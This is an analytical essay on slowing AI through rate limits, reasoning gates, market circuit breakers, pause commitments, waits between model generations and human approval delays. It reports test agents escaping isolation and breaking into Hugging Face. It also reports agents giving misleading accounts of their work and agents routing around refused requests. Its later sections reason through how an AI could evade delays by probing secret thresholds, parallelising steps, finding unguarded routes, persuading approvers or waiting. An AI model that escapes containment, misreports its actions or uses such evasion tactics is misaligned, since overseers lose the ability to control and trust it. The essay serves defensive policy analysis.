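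Models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, researchers combined programs from five models by majority vote, and reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Checkers that work differently, such as programs that test code against fixed rules, avoid this problem for the faults they cover. Ghanem also wants the power to halt everything to sit outside the models, because an attacker who corrupts a shared model corrupts every check that relies on it.

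### arXiv's monthly cap

A rate limit restricts how many actions each person can take in a given period. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, long had a natural rate limit because papers took time to write, but AI tools removed it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers.

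From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter at most two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three in progress at once. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data cannot show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen faster without it. But the cap was always unlikely to reduce the total much, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach the October figure, and a scientist who used to post one paper a year can now post 24 within the limit.

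The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can also take turns submitting, because the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors. Five colleagues could post ten papers a month. This is a mild case of a general problem with rate limits, which work only if one person can't easily act as several. An operator of AI agents can open accounts far more easily than an astronomer can find co-authors. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require each agent to have a permanent identity tied to its legal owner.

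Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time moderators have, and that even rejected papers count toward it. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap that gives it time to improve its moderation tools, so the cap's success depends more on whether those tools improve than on the number of papers in any month.

### Puzzles that cost money to solve

A website that wants to slow down AI agents often can't tell them apart from people. Image puzzles, known as CAPTCHAs, used to separate the two, but models now solve many of them. Making each visitor wait a fixed time doesn't help much either, because an operator can send thousands of agents that all wait at once.

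Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, propose requiring agents to do extra computation instead. Their gates are word puzzles that a program generates from a random word and subject. To solve one, a language model has to connect several pieces of general knowledge, and its operator pays for the text the model produces while it reasons. The site prepares the puzzles in advance and can check an answer almost instantly.

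The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that solving the puzzles with leading models cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. If a puzzle costs the site a tenth of a cent to generate, then at that top ratio an agent's user would pay just under a cent to open one page, which few would notice. Copying a million pages would cost an operator about $9,200 and the site $1,000.

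The delay was much shorter for machines than for people. On a test website, an agent solved all the puzzles within two to five minutes, and an agent that connected directly through a software interface needed 17 seconds. Human volunteers took 11 minutes to solve only some of them. Kumar and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since it stops attackers from hiring people to solve the puzzles cheaply. But a site can't put the puzzles in front of a page that people need to open unless it already knows which visitors are people.

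The price matters more than the wait. It discourages anyone who needs millions of cheap requests, but an attacker who needs only one page, or expects to earn more than $9,200 from a million requests, will pay. The experiment used models from 2025, so the costs have probably changed.

### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to hire and pay one another. They argue that a network of specialized agents could together do any task a person can, even if no single agent could. They want this trade to take place in a controlled market with limited connections to the real economy and circuit breakers modeled on those of stock exchanges.

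The breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources, or agents producing new tools unusually fast. The market might first charge the fastest agents more per transaction or limit how many requests they could make. As a last step, it would pause all non-essential activity. People would then investigate, and trading would resume fully once they had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

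The price could also apply in normal times, as a tiny tax on every interaction. At a hundredth of a cent per message, an agent's owner would pay an extra dollar for 10,000 messages and $100 for a million offers meant to wear down another agent.

Separate thresholds apply to agents' abilities. If a group of agents suddenly did much better on standard tests, or started creating new agents quickly, the market could automatically quarantine the group and cut its computing power. Tomašev and colleagues want this as protection against AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow.

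Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and traders may rush to sell as a halt approaches, which is known as the magnet effect. Tomašev and colleagues would instead keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents so that they cannot game it. This should weaken the magnet effect, but agents could still learn roughly where a threshold is by repeatedly approaching it until the market slows them down. A secret threshold also can't deter agents, since they can't avoid a limit they don't know about.

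Halting agents is also harder than halting share trades. An agent may have handed parts of its task to others, so the market operator must track them all, or the work will continue after the first agent stops. Someone must decide beforehand which activity is "essential", or a pause could interrupt a hospital's orders along with the harmful activity. Like the CME in 2010, the operator controls only its own interface, so the breaker does not stop agents that trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the market's connections to the outside world make it useful but also let harm spread beyond it, and they call for trials of different designs.

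### Who may stop an AI system

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from that model and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

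The next month, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate despite being isolated from one another, and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents at their source, reacted more slowly and traced the attack to them four days later.

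The first stop used export controls and the second was a company defending itself, so neither relied on a law written for AI. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined 40 laws, standards and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. Stock exchanges, by comparison, have detailed rules for reopening after a halt.

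Perez also had two language models from different companies independently classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Incidents involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic harm or harm from false information more often lacked the legal authority to stop it. The 80 percent probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to be reported as an incident.

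Installing a stop button does not guarantee that anyone will press it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of a subway escalator near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but does not settle who should use it or when. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents may not count as high-risk.

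Perez proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop an agent wherever stopping is possible, including at the company that runs the model and the data centers that host it. Authorities could order a stop at the data center in an emergency, and would have a right to the evidence they need to decide. This would help in cases like Hugging Face's, where the victim could protect only its own computers. It would also give governments a powerful tool they could use on thin evidence. Anthropic argued in June that the method the government cited was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities.

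### Promises to pause

An AI company can also commit in advance to slow itself down. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in 2024 as "if-then" commitments. If a model can do something dangerous, then the company delays releasing or developing it until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky's possible tripwires included the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research.

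Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards but did not pause training.

This trigger was much less clear than a garrison's. If Soviet troops had attacked West Berlin, nobody would have doubted that American soldiers were dead. Tests of a model's abilities often leave room for argument, and the company that interprets them is the one that would have to pause.

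In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It said the tests were ambiguous, governments had not followed with regulation, and a single company could not achieve some of the protections it would need against more capable models. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to publishing regular risk reports and says it will delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, publicly defended the change.

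The argument about pace depends on how rivals react. Suppose four companies each run a 2 percent annual risk of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth, more careful company runs a 1 percent risk, for a total of about 9 percent. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 8 percent. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the others' combined risk by more than one point, for example because they no longer feel pressure to match the careful company's safeguards. If it persuades even one of them to pause too, the total falls to about 6 percent. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it holds only if the company has a large influence on its rivals when it stays in the race and little when it leaves.

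Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the change understandable but saw it as a sign that safety methods were falling behind. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The promise was also weak as a commitment device. Schelling's house buyer made the bet with a third party who could collect the $5,000. Anthropic wrote its own policy and could rewrite it, so the only penalty for breaking the promise was some damage to its reputation. A promise like that is least reliable when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when it would matter.

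### A waiting period between models

A law could hold every company to the same promise. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

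Each generation of AI models helps to build the next, so their delays add up, whereas a firm's orders on a stock exchange can all wait at the same time. If a company needs 120 days to build a new model, it can build about three a year, or 1.9 with a 75-day wait after each. If AI makes the building ten times as fast, the company could build 30 models a year without the wait, but only about four with it. Even if building took no time at all, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

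The wait therefore works best against a rapid cycle of self-improvement, the danger that most worries Amodei's supporters. It helps less against a single model that is already dangerous, unless testers find the problem in time and someone has the power to act on it. Amodei also proposes outside testing and government authority to block risky training.

Much depends on how the law defines "much stronger". If the wait applied only when a model was twice as capable as the one before, a company could make seven improvements of 10 percent each and nearly double its model's capability without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait. It would still need a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate.

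*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. After the September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that competition pushes AI companies toward recklessness but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company does have an interest in rules that slow everyone down. That is a reason to check the details of the rules, such as who runs the tests, but it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the November essay also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

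An American law would not bind companies in other countries. In the example above, a foreign company that also built a model in 12 days but did not have to wait would build about seven generations while an American company built one.

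## Whether slower interfaces would hold against a much faster AI

Delays at interfaces would limit what a finished AI system can do with its speed, while a wait between models would slow the building of such systems. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a bank to release a payment or a registry to publish a package, and people could deliberately make those waits longer.

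The benefit depends on how many waits a plan contains. Suppose a plan takes a person t hours of thought and has n steps that must each wait D hours, one after another. A person finishes in t + nD hours. An AI that thinks s times as fast finishes in

t/s + nD

hours. However large s becomes, the AI cannot beat the person by more than a factor of

(t + nD) / (nD).

If a task takes 1,000 hours of thought and 20 waits of one day each, a person needs 1,480 hours, or about 62 days. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast spends one hour thinking and 480 hours waiting, so it finishes about 3.1 times as fast. Thinking a million times as fast would save less than one more hour. With one-hour waits, no AI could finish more than 51 times as fast as a person, and with one-week waits the limit would be about 1.3 times.

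Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, and some people who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic accept it. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

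As on a stock exchange, a delay that applies to everyone does not change who comes first, so the AI still beats a person who waits just as long. But defenders get a full day at each step to notice and stop the AI, and that day does not shrink as s grows.

### Luuk's simulation

In November 2026, Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar result with a different method. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. In the digital version, each test takes one unit of time. There are nine false hypotheses for every true one, and an agent cannot test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others.

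The agents differ only in how well they choose hypotheses. The smart agent picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The ordinary agent picks the best one 10 percent of the time, and the random agent less than 0.1 percent. Luuk then requires authorization to test ten hypotheses that lead to many others, so testing each one takes 20 units. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make every discovery it could reach, over 100 randomly generated environments.

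| Agent | Without authorization delays | With authorization delays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 814 | 927 |
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 146 |
| Smart | 10.5 | 51.5 |

The smart agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, and its advantage over the random one fell from 77.2 times to 18.0. The smart agent had spent almost no time on duds, so the waits made up most of its total.

However, the delays did not slow the smart agent more than the others. It lost about 41 units of time, while the ordinary agent lost about 56. Even with the delays, the smart agent finished in little more than half the time the ordinary agent needed without them, so delaying only the smart agent would not have let the ordinary one win. The smart agent's 41 units are roughly the delay from two authorizations. If it still encountered about two, doubling each wait to 40 units would bring its finishing time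 close to that of an ordinary agent with no delays.

In the physical version, where each test takes 100 units and an authorization multiplies that by five, the advantage over the ordinary agent fell less, from 8.9 times to 5.5. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units without any authorization delays, compared with 9.4 in the digital version. Luuk expects a superintelligent AI's abilities to grow explosively but more slowly wherever progress depends on physical experiments.

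These results assume that the delays hold. No simulated agent can skip, forge or talk its way past an authorization, so the results estimate how much delays help if they work, but provide little evidence about whether they would. The agents also test one hypothesis at a time and cannot invent a faster test. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later experiments, and calls the simulation an illustration, not a model of real AI systems.

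Luuk also warns that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital settings. If a test takes one second, the smart agent without delays finishes in under 11 seconds. An AI that moves money at machine speed, or uses stolen passwords to reconfigure a company's rented servers, could do damage before anyone responds. Luuk therefore wants critical digital systems to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval.

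### Planning ahead and acting in parallel

The formula assumes that the AI and the person need the same 20 waits, but an AI that plans better may need fewer. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI might find the answer in data it already has, combine several tests into one, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. If planning cuts 20 waits to four, the AI finishes in about four days, roughly 15 times as fast as a person who still needs all 20.

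There is a good argument that careful reasoning can avoid some waits for information. General relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 solar eclipse, so a careful thinker did not need to wait for the eclipse. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. Waits for permission are harder to avoid by thinking. Even an AI that is certain what a payment will achieve has to wait for the bank to release it.

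Before it acts, the AI can also plan for whatever the defenders might do during the delay. The defenders cannot start reacting until the first step enters the queue, so a one-day delay gives them one day to counter a plan that the AI may have already worked out in full.

The formula also assumes that the waits come one after another. If all 20 steps can wait at the same time, the whole plan takes a day. Luuk replies that later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones, and that large parallel projects need resources and permissions that defenders can withhold. This reply does not cover stealing from 1,000 accounts, because the thefts don't depend on one another.

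Defenders could cap how many actions each party can have waiting at once. If an AI's plan needs 1,000 actions, each action waits a day, and only ten can wait at once, the plan takes 100 days. The cap fails if the AI can pose as many different parties, and arXiv's monthly limit on papers has the same weakness.

### Routes without a delay

Only steps that the AI cannot take by another route count toward n. If the AI can avoid the delay on 18 of the 20 steps, the plan takes two days. Agents are already designed to try other paths when a user refuses a request, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do. In July 2026, test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

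Some people go further and argue that every complex system contains a flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligent AI would find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, restricting what an AI can do is futile, and safety depends entirely on the AI not wanting to cause harm. But Luuk doubts that superintelligence alone makes it true. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could depends on the system.

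Defenders can improve their odds by putting the delay where the harm happens instead of guarding every way in. A thief may have many ways into a bank's network, but the money can leave through only a few payment systems. The same approach works for software releases and orders for dangerous materials, which also pass through interfaces that somebody runs. Such delays do little against an AI that spreads false rumors or copies itself onto poorly protected computers, because no single operator controls those routes.

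### Persuading the people at the gate

An AI that cannot get around a delay could try to persuade the person in charge to lift it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and people in 18,978 text conversations about policy and charity. In one experiment, the AI competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

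The researchers then gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which reduced the gap to 4.1 points. Without limits, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

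This experiment is good evidence that slowing an interface can remove an AI's advantage. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who moved opinions by almost ten points. The participants were also discussing public policy, not deciding whether to approve a request. An official with clear rules and a reason for suspicion might be harder to persuade, though an AI that could choose which official to approach might do better than it would with an average one.

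Requiring two people to agree helps more than slowing one conversation. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one official to release a dangerous action. If two officials judge independently, the chance falls to 4 percent. Over 50 attempts, the AI would still have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a one-day wait between attempts would spread them over seven weeks, and each refusal would be a warning. If the same argument tends to persuade both officials, the second adds much less protection. Luuk recommends that they also confirm requests through a separate channel, so that no single conversation can hand over control.

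### Steps that look harmless, and an AI that can wait

A reviewer cannot stop a harmful step that looks ordinary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports about agents and their users' files, and finds that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within the limits a user had set but did more than the user asked.

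A longer delay helps against plans whose individual steps look harmless, because reviewers can see more of the plan before any of it takes effect. If an AI submits one step a day and each step waits five days, five steps will be in the queue before the first goes through. But a bank, a software registry and a laboratory supplier may each see only one step. They would have to share information to notice the pattern, and banks have legal duties to keep customers' affairs private.

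An AI might also wait. The formula limits how soon a plan can finish but does not stop it from finishing, so a 20-day delay alone would not stop an AI that is willing to wait. Waiting does risk discovery. If people have a 5 percent chance of noticing the plan on any given day, they have a 64 percent chance of noticing it within 20 days and a 95 percent chance within 60. These figures assume that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the plan is too subtle for anyone to recognize on the first day, people may be no more likely to recognize it on the twentieth.

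Patience is also less useful to an AI that may soon be replaced. If a company retires each model after four months, an AI with a six-month plan would have to keep working after its retirement or persuade its successor to continue the plan.

### Waiting time that nobody uses

Approval requests in programming tools show how little a delay can achieve if people don't use it. The agent waits as long as the user likes, yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests. To test whether people were paying attention, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

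The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check as the default for most customers. Even so, the commands were openly dangerous and the testers had unlimited time, so they would presumably have done worse against an AI that disguised its commands.

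Users can stop checking an agent's requests even if they don't trust it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when they were short of time. Other users turn the requests off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that operators lose their skills as a machine takes over more of the work, and so are least prepared when they are needed most. People who supervise agents all day may therefore become worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people may be unable to find out something as simple as why an agent chose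 a particular tool, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

In the bank example, harm depended on T − D, the defender's reaction time minus the delay. T includes the time people need to understand what they are looking at, so if they would never understand a step, no delay is long enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the related question of whether people can recognize a dangerous process and act in time to stop it.

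Asking people to make fewer decisions is one remedy. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of them may only have wanted a different plan, but they were clearly reading the plans. The programmer Mario Zechner, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, recommends limiting the code that agents write each day to the amount a person can review. Otherwise, small mistakes accumulate faster than anyone notices them.

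*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) proposes pauses at points where people have enough information and can still change the outcome. For example, if an agent chooses a component and builds on it without asking, a developer who reviews the finished work may have to undo much of it, but one who steps in too early may not know enough to decide. The proposal is based on a review of 20 sources, and Reichel and colleagues have not yet tested it.

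*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarizes research in which well-designed delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad. They skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much.

When nobody understands an AI's action, the length of the delay matters less than what happens when it ends. A British bank's hold on a suspicious payment runs out after four business days, and the bank must then decide what to do. A stricter rule would block an action until somebody could explain why it was safe. This would stop an incomprehensible plan, but it would also stop useful actions that people cannot follow, which are much of the reason for building an AI more capable than its users.

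### Who would keep the delays

Anyone who removes a delay gains an advantage over rivals who keep theirs. If two companies give the same AI the plan with 20 one-day waits and one of them removes the waits, that company finishes in an hour and the other in 20 days. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode approval steps for this reason. The law may not prevent this erosion, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act's oversight duties fit poorly with agents meant to work largely without people.

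AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users of a technology set its pace and that cautious institutions matter much less. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals. It also expects AI companies to use superintelligent systems to persuade governments to cut red tape. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has the United States and China set up special economic zones free of some obstacles to using AI. A scenario is not evidence that governments would do this, but competition between countries gives them a motive.

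The doctors' example is weaker evidence about enforced delays. Doctors could start using ChatGPT because no interface prevented it, whereas a company cannot make a payment faster than the payment system allows. A delay is most likely to last when the operator of a shared interface applies it to everyone, because no user can then gain by dropping it alone. The operator may still lose business to an interface without a delay, as Toronto's Alpha exchange did. Delays that cause little inconvenience may also last when they are optional, as Dependabot's cooldown did in the projects that had turned it on.

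Delays also hurt defenders who rely on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers an AI system that monitors chat messages for threats. While staff test and approve an update, the system misses threats that follow a new pattern. If the people behind the threats change their methods every three days and approval takes two, the monitoring works one day in three.

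For this reason, oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while their adversaries speed up their attacks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to government use of advanced AI, because a burst of AI progress could bring problems faster than institutions can handle them.

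Defenders can authorize some reversible actions in advance, as in Ghanem's action envelope, and delay the rest. But a list of authorized actions short enough to be safe if an attacker could use it might leave out updates to the monitoring system, which would then be delayed too.

### Decisive, or only more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that obstacles outside AI systems will limit the systems' power. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, which gives institutions many chances to shape the outcome, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars, one of their main examples, took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could put them on the road.

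AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. On this view, self-driving cars were slow to arrive because AI needed far more data than a person does, and that could change. The reply is strong on the time needed to learn but weaker on the time needed to get permission, because a teenager who learns in 20 hours still has to reach the legal age and pass the test.

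*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts that extra reasoning will bring diminishing returns in the real world, where data are noisy and many processes are chaotic. It contrasts this with mathematics, where AI has recently settled open conjectures. A proof needs no experiments or permission, so n is close to zero. Much of the disagreement is over which dangerous activities resemble mathematics in this respect. Luuk would include many cyberattacks but not new weapons that need laboratory work. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, finds that people also disagree about how quickly AI could gain a decisive capability, and that some who doubt a rapid takeover cite physical and network constraints.

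People who think delay only provides more time may still want it. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare for it and solve the problems it brings. He and five co-authors proposed slowing AI research so that development takes many years, perhaps a decade.

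Whether the extra time is enough depends on what people need it for. Suppose an AI would become too capable to control in two years, and researchers need five years to learn how to make it safe. Delays would have to add at least three years, and anything less would only postpone the danger. Nobody knows how long either would actually take. Luuk asks researchers to measure how delays affect real AI agents in fields with fast and slow feedback, which would at least show how much time each kind of delay can add.
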